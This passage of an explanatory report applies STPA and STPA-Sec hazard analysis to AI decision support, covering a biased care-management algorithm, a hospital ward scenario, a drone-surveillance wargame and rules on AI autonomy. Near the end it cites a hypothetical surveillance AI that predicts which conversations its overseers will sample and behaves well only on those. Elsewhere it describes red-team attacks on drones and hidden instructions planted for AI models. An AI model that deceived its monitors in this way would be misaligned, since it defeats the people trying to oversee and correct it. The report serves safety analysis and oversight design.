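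To measure the effect of this, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the disparity was, but not what a real algorithm with a better target would achieve.

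To find that out, they trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, again without race as an input, and changed only the target. The table shows who and what each one placed in its top 3%.

| Training target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
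| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The new algorithm found fewer of the expensive patients but more of the illness. Obermeyer and colleagues say the manufacturer's original choice was reasonable on its face, because these programmes aim partly to save money and most of the industry also used cost. Someone who mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the first row.

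The doctors who reviewed referrals did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

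Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The 2019 article describes a plan to include such improvements in a later version of the product. Walsh and Schulker's analysis, six years later, does not report whether hospitals received that version or whether more of the sickest patients got care.

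The new target may have a milder form of the same problem. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue in a 2020 *Nature* comment on the case that designers need to model the causes behind their data (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). If access to care is missing from the data, they have to work out how it affects costs and how ethnicity affects access. The same question applies to chronic conditions, because a condition usually enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are on this measure too.

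### The case controller by controller

A statistical study can show that cost was a poor target, but not how an organization came to rely on it. Walsh and Schulker addressed that with CAST, the STAMP method for losses that have already happened. They took death or injury as the loss, and high-risk patients whom the system did not enrol as the hazard. Their control structure has four controllers:

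| Controller | Part in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | Could not see how the model worked; lacked feedback on how well it did in use |
| Machine-learning engineers | Chose the stand-in | Knew little about the medical and social context; had no better measure of need; lacked feedback from use |
| Algorithm | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Predicted future claims instead of future needs |
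| Doctors | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the programme | The model made assignments automatically; they trusted it; they had a similar bias |

Most of these reasons concern what people knew about the algorithm or how they used it, and none is a malfunction. MIT's *A Safety Management System for Health* (2025), a companion to the Veterans Affairs study, similarly attributes hazardous behaviour to many flaws in how the department manages its decision support.

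Some of the reasons are less certain than others. The engineers could have used a better measure of need, though perhaps not a perfect one, since the manufacturer later built its index with the data and software it already had. The evidence about the doctors is also indirect, because Obermeyer and colleagues had enrolment records, which don't show what the doctors believed. Enrolment closely followed the scores, but the doctors may have trusted the algorithm, shared its bias, been short of time or had their choice limited by eligibility rules.

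Walsh and Schulker then look for flaws in the control structure as a whole. One is that the algorithm had a great deal of authority over enrolment, which raises the question of what limits it should have had. Another is poor communication. Administrators and doctors did not know how the model produced its scores, and the engineers lacked their social and medical knowledge. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on equally ill Black patients, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, so somebody could have warned the engineers.

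The third flaw is missing feedback. Administrators, engineers and doctors had no regular information about whom the algorithm chose or how ill those people were. Walsh and Schulker suggest counting enrolled patients' active chronic conditions as a possible measure. The hospital would also have needed to compare Black and white patients with similar scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, because a single average would not have revealed the problem.

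Waiting for complaints would probably not have worked either. Duke University (2026) notes that patients and their families are often the first to detect harm in health care, but that clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them. A patient who doesn't get a place in a programme may not know that the programme exists.

The analysis ends with four recommendations:

- REC-1: include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm
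- REC-2: train the model to predict something else, such as the number of active chronic conditions
- REC-3: collect and publish the algorithm's decisions without identifying patients, so that people can monitor trends across groups
- REC-4: explore other ways to divide the work between the model and people, such as having the model make recommendations to doctors or audit their decisions

REC-2 has the most evidence, because Obermeyer and colleagues measured what happens when the target changes. The other recommendations rest on the reasoning in the analysis. REC-1 and REC-3 also seem worthwhile because they could reveal a bad target before a research team studies it. REC-4 is less certain, because Walsh and Schulker say that giving doctors more of the decision would help only if the doctors don't have the same bias, and the enrolment figures are not encouraging.

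### Is "model misalignment" too broad?

Someone responsible for fixing a system could reasonably object that "model misalignment" is too broad. It covers a cost target, a missing drug record, a new kind of patient and a clinician who misreads a number. Almost any bad decision involves a person or system with an inaccurate model of the situation, so the term may add nothing. A manager told that the cause was model misalignment still doesn't know whether to call the vendor, the safety team or the staff trainer.

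This criticism of the term is fair when an analysis stops there, as the abstract by Harguess and Ward does. An analyst who uses the term also has to specify whose model was wrong, what it was wrong about, and why no feedback corrected it. The four kinds of mismatch help the analyst describe more precisely what the model was wrong about. They require different checks, and a remedy for one can have no effect on another.

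| Mismatch | A check that could reveal it | Possible remedy | Remedy that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy target | Compare scores with the outcome people care about, group by group | Train on a better target | More accurate prediction of the old target |
| Missing context | Ask staff what they would want to know that the model lacks | Add the input, or give someone the job of checking it | Retraining on the same inputs |
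| Changed conditions | Compare recent results with those from when the hospital installed the system | Retrain, or reset the threshold | Explaining the original test results to staff again |
| Misunderstood output | Ask users what the score means | Change the screen or the training | A more accurate model |

In the care-management case, if the manufacturer had decided that the only problem was accuracy, it might have improved the algorithm's prediction of cost. The algorithm would still have been predicting cost instead of health needs.

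Analysts can run these checks without understanding the inner workings of a neural network. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points out that interpreting advanced models is a research area of its own, whereas hazards can come from events and interactions in the surrounding system. But analysts do need some facts about the model. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, which companies usually keep private. A hospital that wants to run the first check should therefore ask what the model predicts before buying it.

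The categories still overlap. The care-management score had a proxy target, but the administrators also misunderstood it if they thought it measured need. If the vendor had called it a cost score, the administrators might have used it only for budgeting, and it would have done less harm. The analyst can record both causes, since the remedies don't conflict.

Some UCAs don't involve a mismatch. The clinician on the ward may know that the drug will wear off at 5 p.m. and that the score doesn't account for that, and still end close monitoring because a sicker patient needs the nurse. If the analyst attributes this decision to a mismatch, the hospital may retrain a clinician who already understood the situation instead of adding the nurse the ward needed.

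## Causes that someone intends

In the scenario for UCA-4, close monitoring of a patient ended too soon because a drug hid the illness, though everyone involved meant well. Someone who wanted the monitoring to end early could get the same result by entering false readings. Either way, the clinician would see two hours of normal numbers, a low score and no alert. An analyst using STPA-Sec looks for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

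### What changes in the analysis

The ward's losses, hazards and five UCAs stay the same, because none of them depends on anyone's intentions. But thinking about attackers may add a few UCAs, because it draws attention to control actions that a safety analyst could overlook. For example, hospital management decides whose accounts can edit patients' records, but the ward's map doesn't show this control action. Adding it reveals a new UCA, in which management leaves an account active after its owner has stopped working at the hospital [H-2, H-3].

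Most of the extra work comes in the fourth step, where the analyst asks who could deliberately cause each UCA and what they would have to change. These questions are easy to leave out. Harguess and Ward call their method STPA-Sec, but their abstract mentions no attacker, and an analyst could find all the causes it lists with ordinary STPA.

### A faithful summary of a false record

In the earlier example of UCA-2, the suggested fluids were dangerous because the patient had heart failure, which was missing from the summary. The next scenario, also invented, has a deliberate cause.

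Someone with access to the record removes heart failure from the patient's list of diagnoses. The patient's blood pressure later drops. The nurse takes accurate readings, and the scoring model correctly raises an alert. The text generator writes a summary using only facts from the record and suggests fluids, which would suit most patients with these readings. The clinician checks the record for contraindications, finds none, and orders the fluids.

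Both models met their specifications, and the clinician did more checking than many people would have time for. If the attacker used an account that was allowed to edit diagnoses, even the record system worked as the hospital had configured it. The attacker only had to make the clinician's process model wrong by changing information that everyone downstream had good reason to believe. *Maritime Cybersecurity as a Contested Control System*, which extends STPA-Sec to ports and shipping, similarly treats the integrity of feedback as one of the things that attackers and defenders compete to control.

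The clinician's check failed because the summary and the diagnosis list were not independent. The same failure could happen by accident if another hospital diagnosed the heart failure and never shared the diagnosis. A program could catch many of those accidents by comparing the diagnosis list with the drug list, since patients with heart failure usually take recognizable drugs. Suppose the diagnosis is missing for one in 50 of these patients, and the drug list gives no sign of it for one in 50. If the two gaps are independent, both occur in one patient in 2,500.

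That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker. If the same account can edit both lists, an attacker who knows they are compared will change both. The analyst therefore has to find out whether one person could alter both sources, as well as whether one mistake could affect both. The patient is a better source here, because an attacker can't change a physical sign such as swollen ankles by editing a record.

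AI adds new ways to attack a system. Walsh and colleagues list three: malicious instructions in text that a model reads, visual patterns designed to make a model misclassify what it sees, and corrupted training data. The ward's text generator reads notes that staff have typed, so hidden instructions are a concern. But if those instructions produced a false summary, a program that compared it with the record might catch the error. The summary in the UCA-2 scenario would pass that comparison, and a team that tested only the language model would find no fault.

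### A wargame with surveillance drones

A wargame lets a team test how well it has anticipated an opponent. In one that Walsh and colleagues presented in March 2026, a blue team defended a surveillance system and a red team planned attacks on it. The blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose safeguards, and the red team used a modified version of the method to design attacks that would get past those safeguards.

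The system is a swarm of drones that watches the perimeter of a military base under one operator's supervision. The operator gives an AI agent the swarm's goals. The flight control system turns mission commands into movements, and a computer vision model searches the sensor data for people or activity. The operator receives alerts and status reports. The flying is largely automated, but the alerts are decision support in much the same sense as the ward's, because a person has to decide how to respond to an intruder.

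Both teams identified the same four losses but numbered them differently. The blue team listed death or injury first, then loss of equipment, failure to defend the base and loss of sensitive information. The red team began with sensitive information and the defence of the base. Their hazards also overlapped heavily:

| Blue team | Red team |
|---|---|
| A drone comes too close to another object in flight | A drone is too close to other aircraft |
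| A drone comes too close to terrain | A drone is too close to the ground or objects |
| The system falsely detects hostile activity; the system misses hostile activity | A drone can't accurately collect and report mission data |
| The system sends information over an insecure channel; the system releases it to someone unauthorized | A drone can't protect mission data |
| An adversary captures a drone | A malicious person gets physical access to a drone |
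| *Not identified* | A drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues say the overlap makes sense because hazards don't depend on how engineers build a system. An uncontrollable drone that flew away would leave the base with less surveillance without violating either separation limit. The blue team might argue that it had covered the uncontrollable drone because such a drone could hit something, but that argument doesn't cover this case.

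The red team lacked full knowledge of the system. It started from what any drone of this kind has to do and used a design method that the slides attribute to Poh to derive five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable on its route, and recognizing what to report. All five existed in the blue team's system. Keeping a design secret may therefore give less protection than its owners expect, because an attacker can work out much of it from the system's purpose.

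Walsh and colleagues describe in detail three attacks on the alerts, all aimed at the same UCA, in which a drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified person is present. In one, the intruders disguised themselves as friendly forces, which failed because the blue team identified its own people with a separate system of tags. In another, the intruders wore patterns designed to hide them from the vision model. The blue team had considered ways to make the model more resistant, but the exercise didn't show whether they would work, and Walsh and colleagues recorded that they would need testing in practice.

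The remaining attack, for which the blue team had no safeguard, succeeded because the drone did what its designers intended. When a drone detects something ambiguous, it leaves its planned route to take a closer look. The attackers give it something ambiguous to investigate, well away from where they plan to enter. While the drone investigates, its camera and vision model work normally, but nobody watches the entry point.

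There is no faulty part to repair, and a drone that ignored anything ambiguous would be much less useful. A second drone could cover the gap, but the red team's list also includes an attack that draws away two drones at once. The ward had a similar weakness when a second patient deteriorated while the clinician was still with the first. The two emergencies on the ward overlapped by chance, but an attacker could time two events to overlap deliberately.

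### The count of 21 attacks

The red team identified 21 potential attacks. Walsh and colleagues judged 20 (95%) relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%). Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed, so ten (48%) succeeded at least in part. The slides list only 20 attacks, with no explanation for the difference.

Only about a quarter of the listed attacks aim directly at an AI model. The others use things such as radio interference, bad weather, the drone's battery, or the operator's attention, which the attackers could overload with alerts from many drones. This supports Walsh and colleagues' finding that the method steers red teams towards the whole system instead of only its AI component.

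The finding that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks has weaker support. The blue team anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, but this was one exercise, and nobody defended the same drones with another method. The totals also don't show whether the attacks that succeeded were mostly ones the blue team hadn't anticipated. If they were, anticipating an attack was valuable. If anticipated attacks succeeded as often as the others, the blue team had a problem with its safeguards that a longer list of scenarios would not have solved.

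### Does STPA-Sec overlook leaks?

Critics argue that STPA-Sec handles confidentiality poorly. A control structure shows commands and feedback, but someone who copies a patient's record may not interfere with either. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, give the example of a vehicle that receives software updates. The control structure leads an analyst to ask whether the vehicle might accept an illegitimate request or drop a valid response, but not who else is reading the messages. Yu et al. also object that the four categories of unsafe control action come from safety engineering and give little guidance on information security.

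In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) had already reported limitations of STPA-Sec after applying it to a hybrid car's battery system. According to Yu et al., these included too little guidance on deliberate causes and no coverage of data exchanges not directly connected to control.

Yu et al. propose a version of STPA-Sec called STPA-DFSec, which keeps the four steps but replaces the control structure with a map of data flows. Its basic unit is a function, such as "encrypt data" or "transmit data", instead of a control action. The analyst asks what would happen if a function did not run, ran in a harmful way, or took too long. The causes may lie in the function itself or in its surroundings, including its inputs, the computing power available and the links it uses.

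Yu et al. tried both STPA-Sec and STPA-DFSec on a digital car key, in which a smartphone locks and unlocks the doors over Bluetooth and a cloud server handles the user's account. Both analyses began with the same losses and vulnerabilities, including a leak of sensitive information. One loss scenario from STPA-Sec could correspond to several from STPA-DFSec. For example, "Smartphone's software is modified maliciously" corresponded to three more specific scenarios: the phone skips encryption but reports success, uses a forged key, or runs an altered algorithm. A single STPA-DFSec scenario could also correspond to several from STPA-Sec, since it could affect registering, logging in and locking the doors, which all use the same functions.

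The data-flow version showed where in the processing a problem could occur, and STPA-Sec showed which of the user's activities it would affect. Yu et al. say their version complements STPA-Sec rather than replacing it. They ran both analyses themselves on what they describe as a "toy example", so the comparison illustrates the difference between the methods but doesn't measure it.

A defender of STPA-Sec can reply that analysts can treat disclosure as a loss. Leveson and Thomas's definition of a loss, which the open-source software organisation Eclipse quotes in its guidance, includes the "loss or leak of sensitive information". The ward's list covers disclosure in L-2 and H-3, and both teams in the wargame included the loss of sensitive information. The car-key study itself supports the reply, because its STPA-Sec analysis found that a phone could register successfully while leaking the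 user's account name and password.

An earlier Norwegian study suggests that putting the loss on the list is not enough. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, analysed a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. "Loss of information" was on their list from the start. After the STPA-Sec analysis, they applied five other ways of modelling threats to the same boat:

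| Method added | What the analyst draws | Further threats found |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | Where data enters, moves and rests | 5 |
| Misuse cases | How someone could abuse each use of the system | 2 |
| Attack tree | The ways to reach one attacker's goal | 1 |
| Business process model | The steps of an operation | 1 |
| Socio-technical security model | Who depends on whom for what | 0 |

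Most of the five threats from the data-flow diagram concerned missing encryption between parts of the boat. When Torkildson and colleagues later drew a diagram that was not limited to control, they also added data paths such as a 4G mobile connection. They recommend doing this before STPA and again afterwards. The numbers are small, and analysts who re-examine a system often find something new whatever diagram they draw, but the threats they found are just the kind the critics would predict.

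The claim that STPA-Sec does not consider confidentiality is therefore too strong, though the control structure does little to show where a leak could happen. Suppose the hospital copies all its records to another site every night. The copy could lead to H-3, but it has no arrow on the ward's map because it neither controls anything nor gives anyone feedback. A data-flow diagram would show it, so the ward's analyst should draw one alongside the control structure.

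### Threat modelling and AI red teaming

Most security teams already use methods other than STPA-Sec, such as threat modelling, which involves working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they are likely to attack. Yu et al. compared seven established security methods and classified six as threat-oriented, meaning that they start from threats rather than from the system's own structure. These methods work well against known threats, because analysts can draw on databases and experience, but less well for a new kind of system that few people have attacked yet.

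In red teaming, people play the attacker against a particular target. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* describes the practice as relatively mature in cybersecurity, where skilled hackers usually try to get into a specific network or building, but says the definition is fuzzier for AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber ones. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The AI red teams did not report scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software.

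Sinha and colleagues object to this division because attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through the AI. They also note that a system can be vulnerable even if every component is secure. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* and want red teams to examine a system from its conception to its retirement. At the start, stakeholders would state what they cannot allow the system to do, which is close to defining losses in STPA. Both are position papers, so neither tests whether broader red teaming finds more.

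For the altered record in UCA-2, the methods provide different information:

| Method | What it could reveal on the ward | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | The clinician's check relies on the same record as the summary | Who would alter a record, and how hard it would be |
| Threat modelling | Which people might want to alter a record and could get access | Harm that nobody intends, such as a badly set threshold |
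| Red teaming of the whole system | Whether an altered record leads to an order before anyone notices | Anything the team didn't try |
| Red teaming of the language model alone | Whether text in the record can make the summary false | The altered diagnosis, because the summary is faithful |

Each method can also help with the others' weaknesses. STPA-Sec produces many scenarios without ranking them. Yu et al. list this as a limitation of their own version too, and suggest adding an existing vulnerability scoring system. Sinha and colleagues recommend that red teams profile likely attackers and concentrate on the highest-risk vulnerabilities. A hospital could use such profiles to decide which scenarios to investigate first. It should be careful about dropping the others, because an attack that seems unlikely may have the same effect as an accident that happens every week.

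*MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) combines STPA-Sec with public databases of attack patterns and software weaknesses, using a reconnaissance drone as its example. The method begins with a meeting of commanders, operators, users and other experts, who define the mission and its unacceptable outcomes. The analysts use STPA-Sec to connect those outcomes to the system's behaviour, then model the components that produce that behaviour. They match the components with entries in the databases and trace each match back to the part of the mission it could affect.

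This lets a team concentrate on components that matter to the mission, although Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case this could be all of them. It also gives the analyst evidence of past attacks or of weaknesses found elsewhere. But a database of software weaknesses probably wouldn't include the attack that distracted the drone in the wargame, because the drone's software had no defect. The analyst would have to find that attack from the control structure, by asking when it would be unsafe to investigate something ambiguous.

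Red teaming can then answer questions that the analysis leaves open, as the wargame showed with the patterns designed to fool the vision model. Finding a weakness may not lead to a repair. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have studied this kind of attack on image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress, so the defenders may have to rely on something outside the model, such as a fence sensor.

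A hospital red team could remove a fictional patient's diagnosis from a test copy of the record and see whether clinicians in a simulation order the fluids. If several careful clinicians do, the hospital will know that telling staff to check the record is not enough.

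## Missing limits on the AI's authority, and the safeguards meant to supply them

If careful clinicians order the fluids in the hospital's simulation, the hospital still has to decide who or what should have stopped them. The ward has no rule about when the text generator may suggest a treatment or what it must check first. Harguess and Ward list "missing constraints on AI autonomy" among the causes of the problems they found. As safeguards, they propose a human on the loop, system boundaries and richer feedback to the operator. They don't specify in their abstract what the missing constraints should contain.

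### What a limit has to cover

A constraint on autonomy states what a system may decide, on what evidence, for how long, and who can stop it. People often specify only what it may decide. For example, a hospital ward could fully follow the rule "the AI suggests and the clinician decides" while the screen showed a two-hour-old suggestion based on incomplete data.

The US military's rules for weapons go further. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from its operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

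The table applies the same four questions to the ward's text generator. The ward and its rules are constructed, as before.

| | Present arrangement | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| What it may decide | It picks any suggestion from an approved list | It may suggest a treatment only after a check for contraindications |
| On what evidence | Whatever the record contains | It may not suggest waiting unless it has the patient's oxygen supply and recent drugs |
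| For how long | A suggestion stays until another replaces it | A suggestion expires after an hour, or when a new result arrives |
| Who can stop it | Hospital management can withdraw the whole system | The nurse in charge can switch off suggestions at any hour, and alerts continue |

The last row matters most at night, when the managers who can withdraw the system are asleep. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which studied how AI companies control the coding agents that their own engineers use. They modelled a generic company using published safety frameworks, regulations and similar documents. Those documents named someone with the authority to expand an AI's deployment, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such a person may well exist inside the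 companies, but outsiders can't check.

### How advice becomes a decision

A hospital can write all four limits into its policy and still lose them in practice. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, where an AI undermines the people in charge of it, and passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The ward's models can't cause active loss of control, but the staff could drift into passive loss of control without anyone changing a rule.

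Defaults are one way this happens. The care-management algorithm's automatic enrolment was an obvious case, but a much weaker default can have the same effect. Suppose the vendor adds a button that opens the suggested order with every field already filled in. The clinician has the same authority as before to write a different order, but doing so takes two minutes, while accepting the suggestion takes one click.

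A higher volume of alerts adds to the time pressure on clinicians. Suppose the ward's clinicians have eight hours between them to deal with the 116 alerts the model raises per 1,000 patients. Each alert gets just over four minutes, although a proper check takes ten. When the vendor's update raises the number to 166, each gets less than three. At some point the clinician starts approving text instead of assessing a patient, and no document records when this happens.

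Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how this might look in a military headquarters. An analyst asks an AI system for targets and receives a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for a plan that uses only aircraft already nearby. The revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius, and the officers weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every formal decision, but the system has determined which targets they see first, which strikes they compare, and the estimate of civilian harm they use to compare them.

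Skill can also fade. A doctor who has always had a risk score may have had little practice at judging patients without one, and so has less independent judgement to weigh against a score that looks wrong. Deferring to the score then becomes more reasonable, which further reduces practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of this loop in military analysts but offer no measurements. A hospital could look for it by hiding the score for a small sample of patients until the clinician has recorded a judgement.

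### Who watches a system that reads conversations

Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which people supervise an AI without approving each of its actions. An intelligence agency has a legal order for access to the chat groups of people it suspects of terrorist motives. An AI agent reads the conversations and flags any in which someone seems to be planning a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bombing threat that nobody has identified.

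The control structure has human controllers at the top. Below them is the monitoring system, which includes the AI agent and the intelligence officer who receives its flags. It makes sense to place the officer here because the officer sees only what the AI has flagged and so can't judge what it misses. The controllers can update the AI, make it more or less sensitive to particular terms, or add a further check before anyone acts on a flag. For feedback, they read samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with threats they hear about from other sources.

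One of the unsafe control actions is that the controllers act too late to withdraw or modify an AI agent that is performing badly. Barrett and colleagues suggest several causes that fit it:

- The controllers depend on the AI and keep using it despite its mistakes.
- They miscalculate its error rate from the samples.
- Testing and approval delay a change while the suspects adopt new code words.
- The AI predicts which conversations the controllers will sample, and behaves well only on those.

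The last cause assumes an AI that deceives its overseers, but the action can come too late even without deception. In an invented example, the AI leaves 10,000 conversations a week unflagged, five of them contain a threat it missed, and the controllers read 200 chosen at random. They have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five each week, so on average they will need about ten weeks to find the first. Reading 400 a week would raise the chance to about 18.5%. The example is generous in assuming that the controllers recognize every threat they read.

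The case has two weaknesses as a guide to limiting an AI's authority. One of the other unsafe control actions is described as the controller putting the AI back into use while believing it is safe. Under Leveson and Thomas's handbook, it should state the actual condition rather than the controller's belief. More seriously, the analysis starts from a list of losses that includes only a bombing. The controllers do have a goal of keeping false flags within set limits, and a later table of scenarios mentions "people impacted by false alarms" once as a loss. But the starting list includes neither those people nor the privacy of everyone whose conversations the AI reads. An analyst who followed the list strictly would have little reason to stop the AI from flagging more and more people.

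### What the rules cover

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 confirms the gap for decision support that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, because it expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets for an officer is hard to describe as a weapon. One could argue that the directive applies if the same program is part of a missile battery, because the directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

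*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also implies that the present definition is too narrow. It argues that the definition must be updated to treat a "kill chain", the steps that lead to an attack on a target, as a weapon system in its own right.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the directive were extended, somebody would still have to decide, for a ranked list of targets, how many minutes of judgement are appropriate and what other evidence the officer must have. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person who is accountable for each engagement, and a careful review of each AI-generated target at every stage. Naming that person in advance would help after a mistake, but it wouldn't give them a way to stop one. Requiring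 "careful review" has the same weakness as telling the ward's clinicians to check the record, unless the rule also limits how many targets one person reviews in an hour.

The directive's text may have changed or be about to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the directive updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also requires the military to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, who fears that the department will move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill.

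In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm summary, notes that NSPM-11 orders a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, which might also contain rules for decision support. Anyone deriving requirements from the directive should therefore check which version is in force and whether the separate policy exists yet.

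Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, focuses on the person who oversees a high-risk system. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence, particularly in systems that make recommendations. It covers "who can stop it" better than most hospital policies do. But a vendor could give the ward's clinician all these abilities on a well-designed screen without adding to the four minutes available for each alert.

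### Constraints for the ward

Legal rules of this kind don't specify what the ward should change, so the analyst goes back to the UCAs and their causes. Inverting UCA-1 alone produced only an instruction to call for help when a patient needs it, but using the causes as well gives constraints that someone can carry out.

| From | Controller constraint | Who has to make it work |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1: no call to the critical-care team | CC-1: Nurses and clinicians may call the team without an alert, and nobody may refuse a call because the score is low | Hospital management |
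| UCA-2: treatment despite a contraindication | CC-2: The screen must not show a treatment suggestion until something has checked it against the patient's diagnoses, allergies and drugs | Hospital management and the vendor |
| UCA-3: alert too late | CC-3: Nurses must take readings often enough for an alert to arrive while treatment can still work | Hospital management |
| UCA-4: monitoring ends too soon | CC-4: Close monitoring must continue until any drug that could hide the illness has worn off and the next readings are normal | Clinician |

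CC-1 and CC-4 limit the scoring model's authority without changing the model. Under CC-1, a low score can't override a nurse's judgement, and under CC-4 it can't end monitoring.

CC-3 must specify a maximum time between readings. Suppose treatment for an illness has to start within two hours of the first signs. The model takes a minute to produce a score, and a clinician may take half an hour to reach the patient and start treatment. That leaves at most 89 minutes between readings. Nurses now take them every four hours, so they would have to take about 2.7 times as many.

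A hospital that can't afford frequent readings for every patient may take them only from high-risk patients, and the obvious way to choose them is by score. The score would then also determine how often each patient is measured, a new power that the hospital might not notice it had granted. A patient wrongly scored as low-risk would get fewer readings, so the model would have fewer chances to correct its mistake. The hospital could reduce this danger by letting nurses add any patient to the frequent list, and by adding some patients at random to see what the model is missing.

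### Testing the three safeguards

Clinicians on the ward already have to order every treatment, so making them humans on the loop, who supervise without approving each step, would weaken control over treatment. It makes more sense for the hospital to give that role to a safety officer who monitors the models on all its wards and can suspend them.

After the vendor's update, this officer could see within days that alerts had jumped from 116 to 166, and could restore the old version. That would address one cause of UCA-1 and UCA-3, a clinician with too many alerts to check. But the patients the model misses produce no events for the officer to see. The officer would also have no reason to notice the falling score in UCA-4, because it was correct for the data the model had.

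Even an officer who notices a problem may act too late. In one scenario from the study by Carlucci and colleagues, a safety team orders the shutdown of an AI agent after it has already produced something harmful. Possible causes include a slow approval procedure and a warning that waits in a queue. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing their coding agents' activity after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has accepted the code. The scenarios are drawn from public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed them in practice. For the ward, they suggest asking how long a suspension takes from the first sign of trouble, and who has to agree.

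The abstract's "system boundaries" presumably means limits on what the AI may do and where. The hospital could restrict the scoring model to the kinds of patients the vendor trained it on. Patients who come straight from surgery would then get no score, so their pain and fast pulse could not distort it. Carlucci and colleagues add a constraint that when safeguards no longer match what the AI can do, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI to what they can cover. On the ward, the text generator could go back to showing only readings after each update until the safety team has checked its suggestions.

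Boundaries do a poor job of preventing a permitted action in the wrong case. Fluids are on the approved list and are right for most patients with low blood pressure, so UCA-2 happens well inside the boundary. A boundary can also create a hazard. If the screen shows nothing for surgical patients, a clinician may assume they are well, so the screen should display "no score for this patient" instead. Some of the most useful boundaries are outside the model, like the tags the drone defenders used to identify their own people.

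Richer feedback would help most with UCA-4. The screen could show that the patient had a drug at 2 p.m. that wears off at 5 p.m., and that the score does not account for it. That one line would supply the missing context and correct the misunderstanding of the output. Management could also receive a monthly count of patients who went to critical care without an alert.

But more information takes time to read, and the ward is already short of time. It can also make a reviewer less independent. Carlucci and colleagues describe a coding agent that sends its changes to a reviewer with an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent said, rather than whether the change is a good idea. They think this would affect careful reviewers as well as rushed ones. Similarly, a paragraph on why a patient needs fluids could make the clinician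 less likely to ask about heart failure. If the anchoring effect is real, it would be better to show the clinician the readings and the drug chart before the suggestion.

Even together, the three safeguards leave some causes in place. They don't detect that an attacker has removed the diagnosis, because the officer, the boundary and the screen all rely on the same record. They also don't help when a clinician ends close monitoring because a sicker patient needs the nurse, since that clinician already has the authority and the information.

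### Does a human reviewer improve the result?

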